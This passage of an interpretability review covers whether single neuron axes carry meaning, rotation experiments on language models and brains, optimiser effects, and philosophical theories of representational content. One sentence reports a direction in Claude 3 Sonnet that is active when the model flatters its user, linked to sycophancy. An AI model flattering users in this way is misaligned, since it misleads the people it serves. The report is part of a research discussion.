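| 1 | 1.08 and −0.85 | (1.25, 1.75) | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.22 and −0.65 | (1.82, 2.32) | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.27 and −0.58 | (1.97, 2.47) | 1.06 |

The output still reaches the target. While the output is too low, a positive feedback number raises the second unit's activation, which makes the unit's outgoing weight rise faster. The outgoing weights therefore drift towards the feedback numbers, and as the match improves, the updates become more like those of backpropagation.

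One step of backpropagation produced activations of (1.25, 0.25) and an output of 1.13, leaving the second unit almost inactive. Feedback alignment made the second unit more active than the first. The input, target, loss and starting weights were the same, so this difference came from the update rule alone.

Lillicrap and colleagues found that feedback alignment worked about as well as backpropagation on handwritten digits. But Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) found in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* that feedback alignment performed far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. In both methods, the hidden units receive an error computed from the targets, so the success on digits shows that small networks can learn useful features from an inexact version of that error.

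Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) went further in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*. They used a kernel machine, which has no hidden units and predicts the target for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Ordinarily the measure of similarity is fixed in advance. Their method learns it by repeating a few steps:

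1. Fit the kernel machine to the training data with the current measure of distance.
2. At each training input, find the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input would alter the prediction most.
3. Multiply each gradient by itself to form a matrix, and average these matrices to get M.
4. Measure the squared distance between two inputs from now on as dᵀMd, where d is the difference between them.

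Suppose the targets depend only on the sum of two coordinates. Once the predictions also depend only on this sum, every gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), and M is proportional to the 2×2 matrix of ones. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ by (1, −1), so their new distance is 0. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) differ by (1, 1), so their new squared distance is 4 if M equals the matrix of ones. The machine treats inputs with the same sum as identical, much as a trained hidden layer might.

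The researchers found a similar matrix in neural networks trained by backpropagation. If W holds a layer's incoming weights, WᵀW closely resembles the average outer product of the gradient with itself, where the gradient is taken with respect to that layer's input. Rotating the rows of W into one another leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the match concerns which differences between inputs the layer amplifies and doesn't favor any set of hidden axes.

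In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to modular arithmetic, the task for which Tan and colleagues found numbers arranged in circles. The kernel machine learned to solve problems it had not seen, and its matrix developed a repeating pattern in which the entry for two numbers depended on the difference between them. Such periodic features can therefore arise from the examples and targets without hidden units or backpropagation through layers.

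## Measurements of whether single axes carry meaning

Researchers can test whether single axes carry meaning by rotating a trained network's representation and measuring whether its single axes become less informative. A rotation changes the axes of the representation but not its geometry, so any drop in informativeness must come from the change of axes.

Suppose one unit's activation tracks how favourable a film review is and another's tracks how long it is, and the two vary independently and by the same amount. Rotating them by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and difference, each divided by 1.41. A probe can still recover favourability perfectly, but the best single axis now correlates with it at only 0.71. In a layer with 768 such features, each on its own axis, a random rotation would cut the best correlation from 1 to about 0.12. If the units were already random mixtures, another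 random rotation would make no difference on average.

### An early disagreement about image networks

Two early studies of image networks reached opposite conclusions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions in activation space. The images for a random direction seemed to share a theme as readily as those for a unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in single units.

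In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues (2017) used images in which people had marked where objects, parts, materials and colours appear. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the region where it was most active overlapped enough with the region marked for that concept. When they randomly rotated the representation, far fewer axes matched any concept, although the representation could still separate the image classes as well as before.

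The methods differ in what they can detect. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye, and people can find a theme in many sets of images. Similar images also have similar activations along every direction, so the most extreme images along a random direction will often resemble each other. Bau and colleagues counted matches under a fixed criterion, so they could compare units and rotated axes directly. Their count covers only concepts that someone had labeled, but this limitation is the same before and after the rotation. Both observations can be true, since random directions may often look meaningful but match a definite concept less often than units do.

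### Axes that recur in vision and hearing

An axis can also be special without matching a human concept, if it also appears in other networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) tests for this by pairing the units of two networks so that the average correlation within pairs is as high as possible. If the networks differ in size, a unit can be matched partly to each of several units. In deep layers of both artificial and biological networks, the units' responses matched better than expected by chance.

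Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, applied tests of this kind to brain recordings and to networks trained on natural images and sounds. The axes were consistent across individual brains, and across artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives. They also matched between brains and networks that processed the same sense. Nobody had assigned meanings to the networks' axes, so people's labels for the units can't explain the agreement. Khosla and colleagues also found that the original axes had practical advantages, such as requiring fewer active units and less wiring to later stages.

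### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues carried the test over to language in November 2026. They studied 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers and three were Mamba models, which use a different architecture. The measurements came from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. The procedure has four steps:

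1. Choose a set of targets, such as the units of another model, and record how they and the model's axes respond to the same sentences.
2. On one part of the sentences, find the single axis that correlates most strongly with each target, whether positively or negatively.
3. On sentences held back from that search, measure the correlation within each pair and average over the targets.
4. Repeat the search and the measurement after random rotations of the model's axes.

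Step 3 needs new sentences because the best of several hundred axes will correlate with almost anything on the sentences used to select it. Khosla and Williams warn that one-way matching can also make a wide layer look similar to everything. A rotation doesn't change the width, so this doesn't bias the comparison between the original ("native") axes and the rotated ones.

To compare models, de Varda and colleagues matched Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second copy trained from a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. For the comparison with brains, they used scans of people reading 627 sentences across two experiments, and the targets were voxels (small blocks of tissue) in the brain's language areas. Rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment (about 17%)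 and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other (about 27%).

The remaining targets were linguistic features. Some were yes-or-no properties, such as whether a made-up word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a phrase like "caterpillars, and other insects" names the right category. Others were people's ratings of 13,372 words for sensory qualities, such as how strongly one can see or smell the thing, and emotional qualities, such as how pleasant it is.

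| Target | Fall in correlation after random rotation | Cases in which the native axes did better |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
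| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

### How small the effect is

The effect is consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of a target's variance, and one of 0.25 for about 6%, so most of the agreement between single axes in different models remains after a random rotation. This is probably because activations vary mainly along a few directions that the models share, and almost any axis partly aligns with them.

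The brain correlations are lower still, partly because the scans are noisy. Even for the most reliable voxels, which the main analysis used, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second. In the second experiment, the advantage of the native axes became marginal when the researchers counted only positive correlations as matches. They traced this to one large GPT-2 model in which all the units of the late layers shared a common direction.

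To see how much better the axes could be, de Varda and colleagues trained a rotation to give the highest possible matching score and tested it on new data. It beat the native axes for every model and every target. In the brain data, the scores across all language-responsive voxels were as follows:

| Axes | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Native | 0.044 | 0.047 |
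| Best rotation found | 0.057 | 0.067 |

The native axes closed just over a third of the performance gap between a random rotation and the best one. They fell further short of the best rotation when the targets were other models or linguistic features. A single rotation for all 16 feature tasks worked almost as well as a separate rotation for each, so the native axes did not fall short merely because different tasks need different axes.

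However, the best rotation uses the targets to choose its axes. For linguistic features, it resembles a set of linear probes with directions at right angles to each other. Its high scores show that the information lies along some direction, but not that training placed it on an axis.

De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning that they carry more information about these targets than random axes do, but less than the best available ones. An axis can meet this description and still respond to many things. The result also does not show whether the model uses this information.

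The researchers also fitted a linear readout for each linguistic feature and measured how unevenly it weighted the units. For example, a readout with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) relies on one unit out of four. Rotating the axes can change these weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which gives the same output but uses every unit. In all 12 models, the readouts concentrated their weight on fewer units on the native axes than after random rotations. A later layer could therefore obtain these features from relatively few units. But the researchers fitted these readouts themselves, so the model's own layers may extract the features differently.

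### Nonlinear functions that act on each unit

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes privileged when something in the network makes features tend to line up with them. A function such as ReLU does this because it acts on each unit separately. The paper shows that even then, features often don't line up with the axes.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether retraining later layers could compensate for a rotation. In an image classifier with 92% accuracy on small photographs, they rotated the sums going into the first layer's nonlinear function. They then froze that layer, retrained all the later ones and repeated the procedure one layer deeper. Retraining could not compensate for the rotations. The error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random weights, and it rose more in deeper layers.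 A rotation before a nonlinear function can therefore destroy most of the benefit of training a layer.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers with an extra loss term that either rewarded or penalised similarity to the axes of a reference network. At every layer, the networks trained to match the reference classified images more accurately than those trained to differ from it, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. The researchers attribute this to the nonlinear functions. But their matching score also depends on the overall geometry, so the penalty may have damaged that as well as the axes.

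If nonlinear functions create the privileged directions, changing the function should change those directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes a tool for detecting whether activations cluster around such directions or avoid them. The directions can differ from the axes of single units. For example, if a layer rotated its sums, applied ReLU and rotated the results back, the privileged directions would be those along which ReLU had acted.

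This explains why a layer might have privileged axes, but different networks could still put different features on them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve the same hard task are more likely to be alike. The theory extends this to single units in layers where the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. This would explain why units that respond to edges at particular angles appear both in the early layers of image networks and in the visual cortex. De Varda and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't predict privileged axes in the residual stream, where no such function acts on the axes.

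### Why the residual stream can rotate almost freely

A transformer's layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and rotating the outputs before adding them gives the same result as rotating their sum. Suppose one layer adds (1, 2) and another adds (2, 2), for a total of (3, 4). The rotation that sends (3, 4) to (5, 0) sends the two contributions to (2.2, 0.4) and (2.8, −0.4), which also add up to (5, 0). If later weights undo the rotation and the normalisation steps are compatible with it, the model's output stays the same.

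*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) tested this freedom by training 12-layer transformers with a fixed rotation inserted partway through. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same quality. In another experiment, an extra loss term pushed the middle layers to organise their activations around a randomly chosen set of perpendicular directions. The layers adopted these directions, and performance on later tests didn't suffer. However, quite a few training runs failed in this setting, even without any rotation, and the averages exclude them.

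Oskin observes that the readout vectors for the tokens are meaningful directions in an otherwise arbitrary space, as the proofs about last-layer representations would suggest. But these directions are usually mixtures of many axes, so they don't give single axes a meaning.

### Optimisers that treat each weight separately

If neither addition nor the readout favours the native axes, the preference that de Varda and colleagues measured must come from somewhere else. To find its origin, they compared pairs of Pythia models with different random seeds at 29 points in training, for five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the native axes outperformed rotated ones by an average of 0.003, which was not statistically significant. By the end, the advantage had grown to 0.014, with the largest increase after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps. Most of the preference therefore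 develops during training, although the architecture may contribute a little.

The main suspected cause is Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Ordinary gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, but Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients move nearly as far as those with large ones.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Gradient descent moves the weights along that line, while Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), both methods move along the first coordinate, which is the line (3, 4) in the original coordinates. The rotation changes the direction of Adam's step but not of gradient descent's, so the choice of coordinates affects what Adam learns.

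Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) measured how rotation affects training with Adam in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*. They left the networks unchanged but rotated the gradients before passing them to Adam, then rotated the updates back. A random rotation of all the weights together slowed the training of a small GPT-2 model by 16% and of an image transformer by 96%, but barely affected ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Adam is therefore unlikely to be the reason convolutional networks have strongly privileged axes, which can already be explained by their nonlinear functions.

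The effect also depended on which weights the rotation mixed. Mixing the incoming weights of a single unit did no harm and slightly helped GPT-2, but mixing its outgoing weights, which lead to different units in the next layer, slowed training. In the last step of a transformer block, the outgoing weights lead to different axes of the residual stream, so Adam can treat these axes differently.

De Varda and colleagues propose that an axis of the residual stream may receive most of its input from a few units inside a block. Those units come after a nonlinear function, which makes their axes privileged, and the residual axis could take on their pattern of responses. Adam might encourage this by scaling the update to each connecting weight separately. They cite a 2024 study by Caples and Neuhaus that traced privileged axes in the residual stream to Adam, but they leave the question of whether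 those axes inherit their privilege from units inside the blocks for future work.

Maes and colleagues found that Adam trained GPT-2 faster on rotated axes computed from the gradients than on the native axes. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser based on this principle, which trained language models about 1.3 times as fast as a standard version of Adam. If Adam causes the preference for native axes, that preference may be weaker in models trained with such optimisers.

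### What changes with the random seed

The privileged axes of two networks may still differ. The rotations that Brown and colleagues applied seriously damaged the classifier, so its axes clearly mattered. But when they trained networks from different random seeds and reordered the units to match as well as possible, the correlation between matched units stayed well below 1. Making the networks up to 32 times as wide hardly changed it. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained copies matched each other less well than two untrained ones.

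This result and de Varda and colleagues' finding that the preference for native axes grows with training can both be true, because Brown and colleagues measured how well the units matched, while de Varda and colleagues measured how much of the match a random rotation removes. In four of the five Pythia sizes, the match peaked within the first 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered. The part that depended on the native axes grew slowly throughout.

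Networks can also have matching axes simply because they share early layers. Brown and colleagues trained a network, copied its first two blocks into a new one, froze them and trained the rest from fresh random weights. The later layers of the two networks then matched much more closely. In networks with a residual stream, later layers add to the output of earlier ones, which may be why the match extended to the later layers.

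*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the strongest claim that models trained from different random seeds share no axes. It compares nine Pythia-70M models that differed in their seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model usually reconstructed the activations in another model's inner layers worse than their mean would. After McCann rotated the second model's activations to fit the first's, the autoencoder accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance. McCann concludes that a completely random rotation relates the axes of models with different seeds.

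Two of the tests behind this conclusion could give the same results if the axes had only been reordered. The first measures the fitted rotation's distance from the identity, which leaves every axis in place. The distance was 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation of 512 axes, but a reordering that moves every axis also gives √(2 × 512) = 32. The second checks whether the rotation's angles are evenly spread, and the angles of a reordering can be evenly spread too. The distance to the nearest reordering is more informative. It was 29.6, about what a random rotation would give, whereas a pure reordering would give zero.

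So the models are not reordered copies of each other. This is compatible with de Varda and colleagues' result, because such a comparison could easily miss a preference as weak as theirs. They also included a pair of Pythia-160M models that differed only in their seeds. That pair matched better than any other, at 0.30 on the native axes, but its score fell about as much after rotation as the scores of pairs from different families, so whatever makes the axes recur doesn't depend on the models sharing an architecture.

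Oskin found a similar separation between two transformers trained from different seeds. After he aligned the models by their readouts, the directions that carried concepts in one model's middle layers were about 90 degrees from those in the other's, as unrelated directions would be.

### Superposition and single axes

Under superposition, a single unit responds to several unrelated things, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. De Varda and colleagues point out that such a unit can still carry more information about those things than a random direction does, so superposition alone does not show that single axes lack meaning.

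A unit can lack a single meaning and still be far from arbitrary. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features and a unit responds equally to three of them. Its correlation is 1/√3, or 0.58, with each of the three and zero with the other 997. A random mixture of all 1,000 typically has a correlation of about 0.03 with each feature, and about 0.1 with the one it tracks best. Rotating the representation would replace the three-feature unit with something much closer to a random mixture.

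Superposition can also hide agreement between networks. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) considers two networks that represent the same features but group them differently. If one network's units combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best-matched units share only one feature and have a correlation of 0.5. If instead one network has a separate unit for each feature and the other mixes n features equally in each unit, the best correlation is 1/√n.

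Longon and colleagues showed that random seeds produce such differences in practice. They trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 units and then reconstruct them. Almost every unit's combination of the features that both networks had learned had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. When they replaced the units with the directions found by sparse autoencoders, the match rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with eight, probably because the two networks had learned few features in common.

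## Philosophical accounts of what gives an activation its content

The measurements in the previous section score an axis by how closely its activation correlates with something, but every activation correlates with many things. Suppose a hidden unit in an image classifier is active for nearly all photographs of dogs and for a few photographs of foxes at dusk. The unit might stand for dogs and occasionally be wrong, or it might stand for dogs and foxes at dusk and never be wrong. The correlations are the same in both cases. Philosophers call what a state stands for its content, and they have several competing accounts of what determines it. They developed most of these accounts with brains in mind, but they apply fairly easily to hidden units.

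Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle, the internal state that carries the content. They point out that researchers use "feature" for both the vehicle (a direction in activation space) and the content (a property of the input, such as a curve). Researchers can therefore find a direction easily and still be unsure of its content.

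The sign % means percent because people agree that it does, and an output unit means "dog" because a programmer matched it with that label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls such meaning derived, and contrasts it with the contents of thoughts, which don't seem to depend on any agreement. Nobody matched the hidden units with anything, so if they have content before someone names them, it must come from another source.

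### What the state varies with

On the simplest account, a state stands for whatever causes it, or whatever it reliably varies with, as the number of a tree's rings varies with its age. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people commonly interpret hidden units this way, taking a unit to represent cats if cats typically activate it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised what he called the disjunction problem against this account. If foxes at dusk also activate the dog unit, then they are among the causes of its activation, and its content becomes *dog or fox at dusk*. The unit is then no longer mistaken when it activates for a fox at dusk. The same reasoning applies to any other input that seems to activate the unit wrongly, so the unit could never misrepresent anything.

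Besides confusable animals, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers other unwanted causes of a thought about a dog. These include electrodes in the brain, a question about what kind of animal Fido is, and every step between the dog and the thought, such as the image on the retina. Some of these have close counterparts in hidden units. A researcher can set an activation by hand. A dog always affects the unit through a file of pixel values, so a causal theory has to explain why the content is *dog* and not *this kind of pixel pattern*.

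One reply is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions. For a classifier, normal conditions might mean clear, well-lit photographs. But even in those photographs, pixel patterns also cause the activation. Fodor also asked why the content would then be *dog* and not *dog in good light*. Philosophers have no agreed way to pick out the right causes without already assuming some content.

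Even a perfect correlation can depend on the conditions in which it is measured. Fred Dretske, who developed an influential theory of information, observed that a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor only until squirrels start ringing doorbells. Likewise, the dog unit would indicate dogs perfectly in a test set without foxes, but less well with the same weights once foxes were added.

### What the state was selected or trained to do

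Teleological theories allow for error by tying content to function. Even a failing heart has the function of pumping blood, because natural selection favored earlier hearts that pumped blood. Making thumping sounds is not its function, although it makes them just as reliably. If the dog unit has the function of responding to dogs, its response to a fox is a malfunction.

Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a case that troubled him. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can draw them upwards, which kills them. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen. But the magnets indicate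 low oxygen by indicating magnetic north, and if that is their function, they misrepresent nothing, because the bar magnet changes the local field.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use a state, which she calls its consumers. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so on Millikan's theory the frog's visual state means *frog food*.

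Millikan's and Dretske's approaches can assign different contents to the same hidden unit. A unit in the wolf classifier that relies on snow might respond only to snow and raise the score for "wolf". Its response would have reduced the loss during training only when the animal was a wolf, so Millikan's approach suggests the content *wolf*, while Dretske's leaves room for *snow*. Paul Pietroski objected to a similar consequence of Millikan's theory. He imagined creatures called kimu, which enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill each morning to see it. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state that red triggers in a kimu means that there are no snorf around, even if the kimu has never seen one and would not recognise it. Millikan accepts this result.

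Whether training with a loss function can supply a function of this kind depends on what counts as a suitable history. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines a system's task functions as outcomes that it produces robustly and that have one of two further origins. Either someone designed the system to produce them, or one of three processes stabilised them: natural selection, learning from feedback or, for organisms only, a contribution to survival. In one of Shea's examples, a person learns to press F for one image and J for another because correct presses earn points. The points need not have evolutionary value. Feedback on near misses also counts, which suits a loss that falls by degrees as outputs improve.

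Backpropagation seems to meet the learning condition. It adjusts a unit's incoming weights according to the unit's effect on the loss, so a trained unit responds as it does partly because of how its earlier responses affected the loss. One could object that gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights and doesn't select among competing variants. Justin Garson argues that retaining some variants over others is enough for selection, even if nothing reproduces, while Shea's definition lists learning separately and so doesn't require selection.

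On this account, the activations of a language model with random weights would have no content, even when a probe can recover a text's topic from them, because no feedback has shaped the model's hidden units.

On this account, content also depends partly on the loss function. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model trained only to predict the next word would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because its loss compared its outputs only with text, not with the facts. Fine-tuning on human ratings can give the model the task of answering truthfully, because raters reject answers for being false. "Warsaw" would then be a failure.

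The same reasoning applies to the dog unit, which was trained with a loss that compared outputs with labels. If the annotators had regularly labelled foxes "dog", training would have reinforced the unit's response to foxes, and the function that training stabilised would have been closer to detecting what annotators call a dog.

### What later layers do with the state

On accounts based on use, a state's content depends on its effects. A state represents dogs if it leads to processing and behaviour directed at dogs. Chalmers gives an example from Anthropic, whose researchers amplified one direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that its output kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge. On these accounts, this effect is evidence that the direction represents the bridge, whatever usually activates it.

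Chalmers thinks that information explains perception well but abstract concepts such as addition or democracy poorly, and that use explains abstract concepts better but often leaves the content indeterminate. Philosophers therefore increasingly combine the two. Interpretability methods divide similarly, since probes depend on information, while editing a model's activations or weights to change its answers depends on use.

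Even strong evidence of both kinds can fail to settle what an activation represents. Anthropic's researchers also found a direction that is active when the model flatters its user, which they associated with sycophancy. As Chalmers points out, a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The direction might be part of a tendency to flatter without representing flattery.

Baker and colleagues give a biological example of the same difficulty. Scientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to dark moving spots and makes the frog snap at them, but they still dispute whether activity in that part represents food or small moving objects. Knowing that a state causes a behaviour isn't enough to determine how to describe what the state represents.

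An activation's content can also depend on whose use counts. A pattern of brain activity may represent a melody to the person hearing it, but a security system that records the pattern can treat it simply as that person's signature. Similarly, a language model's later layers use a sentence vector to predict words, but a search engine that stores the same vector uses it to rank documents. On a use account, the same numbers could have different contents in the two systems.

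### How states relate to each other

According to structural accounts, content lies in a pattern of relations, as on a map. The distances between dots on a map match the distances between towns, even though a dot doesn't resemble a town. Rats have brain cells that are each most active in a particular place, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In some models of route planning, rats use this correspondence to find the shortest way to a goal.

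Language models contain similar correspondences. Williams discusses a 2021 study in which the similarities between models' representations of colour words partly matched the similarities between the colours. But correspondences are easy to find. Distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Braun and colleagues arranged a digit classifier's hidden representations into a picture of two elephants. Those representations closely matched the structure of an elephant's outline, but nobody would say that the classifier was thinking about elephants.

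Relations alone may also fail to determine which state stands for what. If the twelve months were evenly spaced around a circle, one could rotate the labels to any of 12 positions, with or without reversing their order, and every distance between months would stay correct. The distances therefore allow 24 assignments and don't determine which point is January.

Most structural accounts also require the system to exploit the correspondence. For Williams, this means that later processing must be sensitive to the relations, and that success at the system's task must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented. He finds some evidence for the first requirement in work by Merullo and others (2024), who extracted the vector that a language model added when it turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding this vector to the model's activations for other countries often moved the model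 towards their capitals, but had no effect in 37% of cases.

The second requirement is harder to test because texts have a structure of their own. A model might arrange colour words according to how people use them, and match the structure of the colours only because usage matches it too. The circle of months raises the same doubt, since its shape follows from word counts. Williams suggests looking for cases where text and world differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's geometry towards the real capitals or towards the common word pairs, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. For a model trained only on next-word prediction, performance would have to mean predicting text, but even such a model could use a map of the real capitals as an intermediate step.

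### A network assembled by chance

In a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987, lightning hits a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact physical copy of a living person. The copy, Swampman, behaves exactly like the original but has no past. The accounts conflict on whether his thoughts have content.

A neural network equivalent of Swampman would be a network whose randomly set weights happen to match those of a network trained on millions of photographs. The two networks would produce the same hidden activations and outputs for every photograph. An ordinary copy of the trained network would not be a Swampman, because its weights result from the training.

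| Account | What determines the content | Does the chance duplicate have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information, measured now | What the activation varies with | Yes |
| Information, under training conditions | What the activation varied with in training | No |
| History | What selection or feedback stabilised | Not at first |
| Present use | What later layers do with the activation | Yes |
| Structure alone | Relations among activations | Yes, but far too many contents |
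| Exploited structure | Relations that explain success at a task | Only if something besides training sets the task |

According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that a new Swampman's states have no settled content. Once Swampman begins to interact with his surroundings and learn from feedback, his states can acquire content through their role in successful behaviour. A theory that recognised only evolutionary history could not account for this, and it would have trouble with any artificial network, trained or not.

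Shea insists that a system's functions depend partly on its history. If functions were defined by future benefits, a system would have too many of them, because almost any behaviour would be beneficial in some circumstances. Future benefits also can't explain why a system behaves as it does now, whereas past feedback can.

His reply works less well for networks than for people. Engineers usually freeze a classifier's weights before deploying it, and a frozen duplicate would never learn from feedback. Shea's survival condition wouldn't help, since it covers only organisms. At most, the duplicate might get a purpose from the people who chose to use it, in which case its content would be derived.

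If the duplicate were trained further, its weights would hardly change, because it already performs as well as the trained network and its errors would be small. It is unclear whether feedback that hardly changes the weights has stabilised anything. The case that it has is stronger with weight decay, because the weights would shrink if error signals did not keep restoring them. Similarly, some theories of biological function allow a trait to keep its function through selection that only removes harmful mutations.

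The main drawback of a historical account is that someone who received the two files of weights could not tell which network had content. The philosopher Rosa Cao notes that such accounts fit awkwardly with cognitive science and neuroscience, where researchers posit representations freely. Chalmers's approach is a compromise. Content may depend partly on the environment, so that "water" refers to whatever liquid fills the local lakes, but he argues that a system also has narrow content, which depends only on its internal states. The narrow content of "water" might be something like "the clear liquid around here". The two networks would have the same narrow content, and Chalmers thinks this may be enough for many purposes in interpretability.

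### Why agreement between models doesn't settle content

The disjunction problem remains when we compare networks. If two classifiers both respond to dogs and to foxes at dusk, their similarity matrices could match perfectly whether the foxes are errors in both networks or part of the content in both.

Landau and Keren make this argument against the strongest reading of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that growing similarity between models shows they are recovering the structure of reality. They think the evidence also fits a more modest claim, that training on large amounts of data leads models to organise information in similar, useful ways. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to identify which internal states carry content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure, and trace their causal role in the model.

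They also suggest that the chance similarities found by Gröger and colleagues are a practical consequence of the disjunction problem, but the two problems seem different. Shuffling the inputs can show how much similarity arises by chance. Even if two models are much more similar than that, it could still be unclear what either of them represents.

Baker and colleagues doubt that research needs a single account. Their survey distinguishes states that carry information, states that carry relevant information in a usable form, and states that a system actually uses. Each notion suits different research, so they think it matters much less which one is really representation. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which notion the visitors had in mind when thinking about representations and which they relied on in their publications. Some researchers thought in terms of actual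 use but published evidence only of usable information. None reported relying on a more demanding notion in their publications than in their thinking. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that researchers may mean more by "representation" than the evidence in their papers shows.

### What intrinsic meaning would have to be

None of these accounts supports intrinsic meaning, in the sense of meaning that a single activation has by itself. An activation of 0.7 could belong to a dog unit in one network and a snow unit in another. The information it carries depends on the inputs that produce it, its function depends on the network's history, its use depends on later weights, and its place in a structure depends on other activations.

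Meaning could still be intrinsic to a whole network, in the sense that the network's present organisation determines it. Accounts based on present use and Chalmers's account of narrow content come closest to supporting this view. Structural accounts support it only if the network's organisation also determines what counts as success. Historical accounts rule it out, because on those accounts two identical networks can differ in content if their histories differ.

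"Intrinsic" can also mean independent of the reader, and the accounts give more support to intrinsic content in this third sense. What an activation varies with, what feedback stabilised and what later layers do with it are facts about the network, its inputs and its past, whether or not anyone names the unit. A trained hidden unit can therefore have content of its own, though perhaps not content that matches any human word. Content also need not belong to a single unit. If a rotation changes the axes and the readout compensates, the information, the geometry and the effect on the output stay the same. Whatever content they supported can then survive, carried by a direction that no longer lies along any axis.

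## Reading an embedding in practice

An engineer finds that one axis of a sentence embedding is high for favourable reviews and low for unfavourable ones, and calls it the sentiment axis. Researchers often interpret axes in this way. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025), for example, scores the axes of BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet embeddings by how much information each encodes about nine linguistic properties. By calling the axis "sentiment", the engineer makes several claims, and each needs a different check.

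Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported the best-known axis of this kind in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network, without sentiment labels, to predict the next byte in the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network processes a text in order, updating the activations of 4,096 units as it goes, and the final activations serve as the text's embedding. A threshold on one unit's activation classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that this unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

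### A probe and a control task

A probe can succeed because the embedding contains a property or because the probe has memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model that gives every word in a sentence its own vector. They also trained probes on a control task, for which they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

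| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
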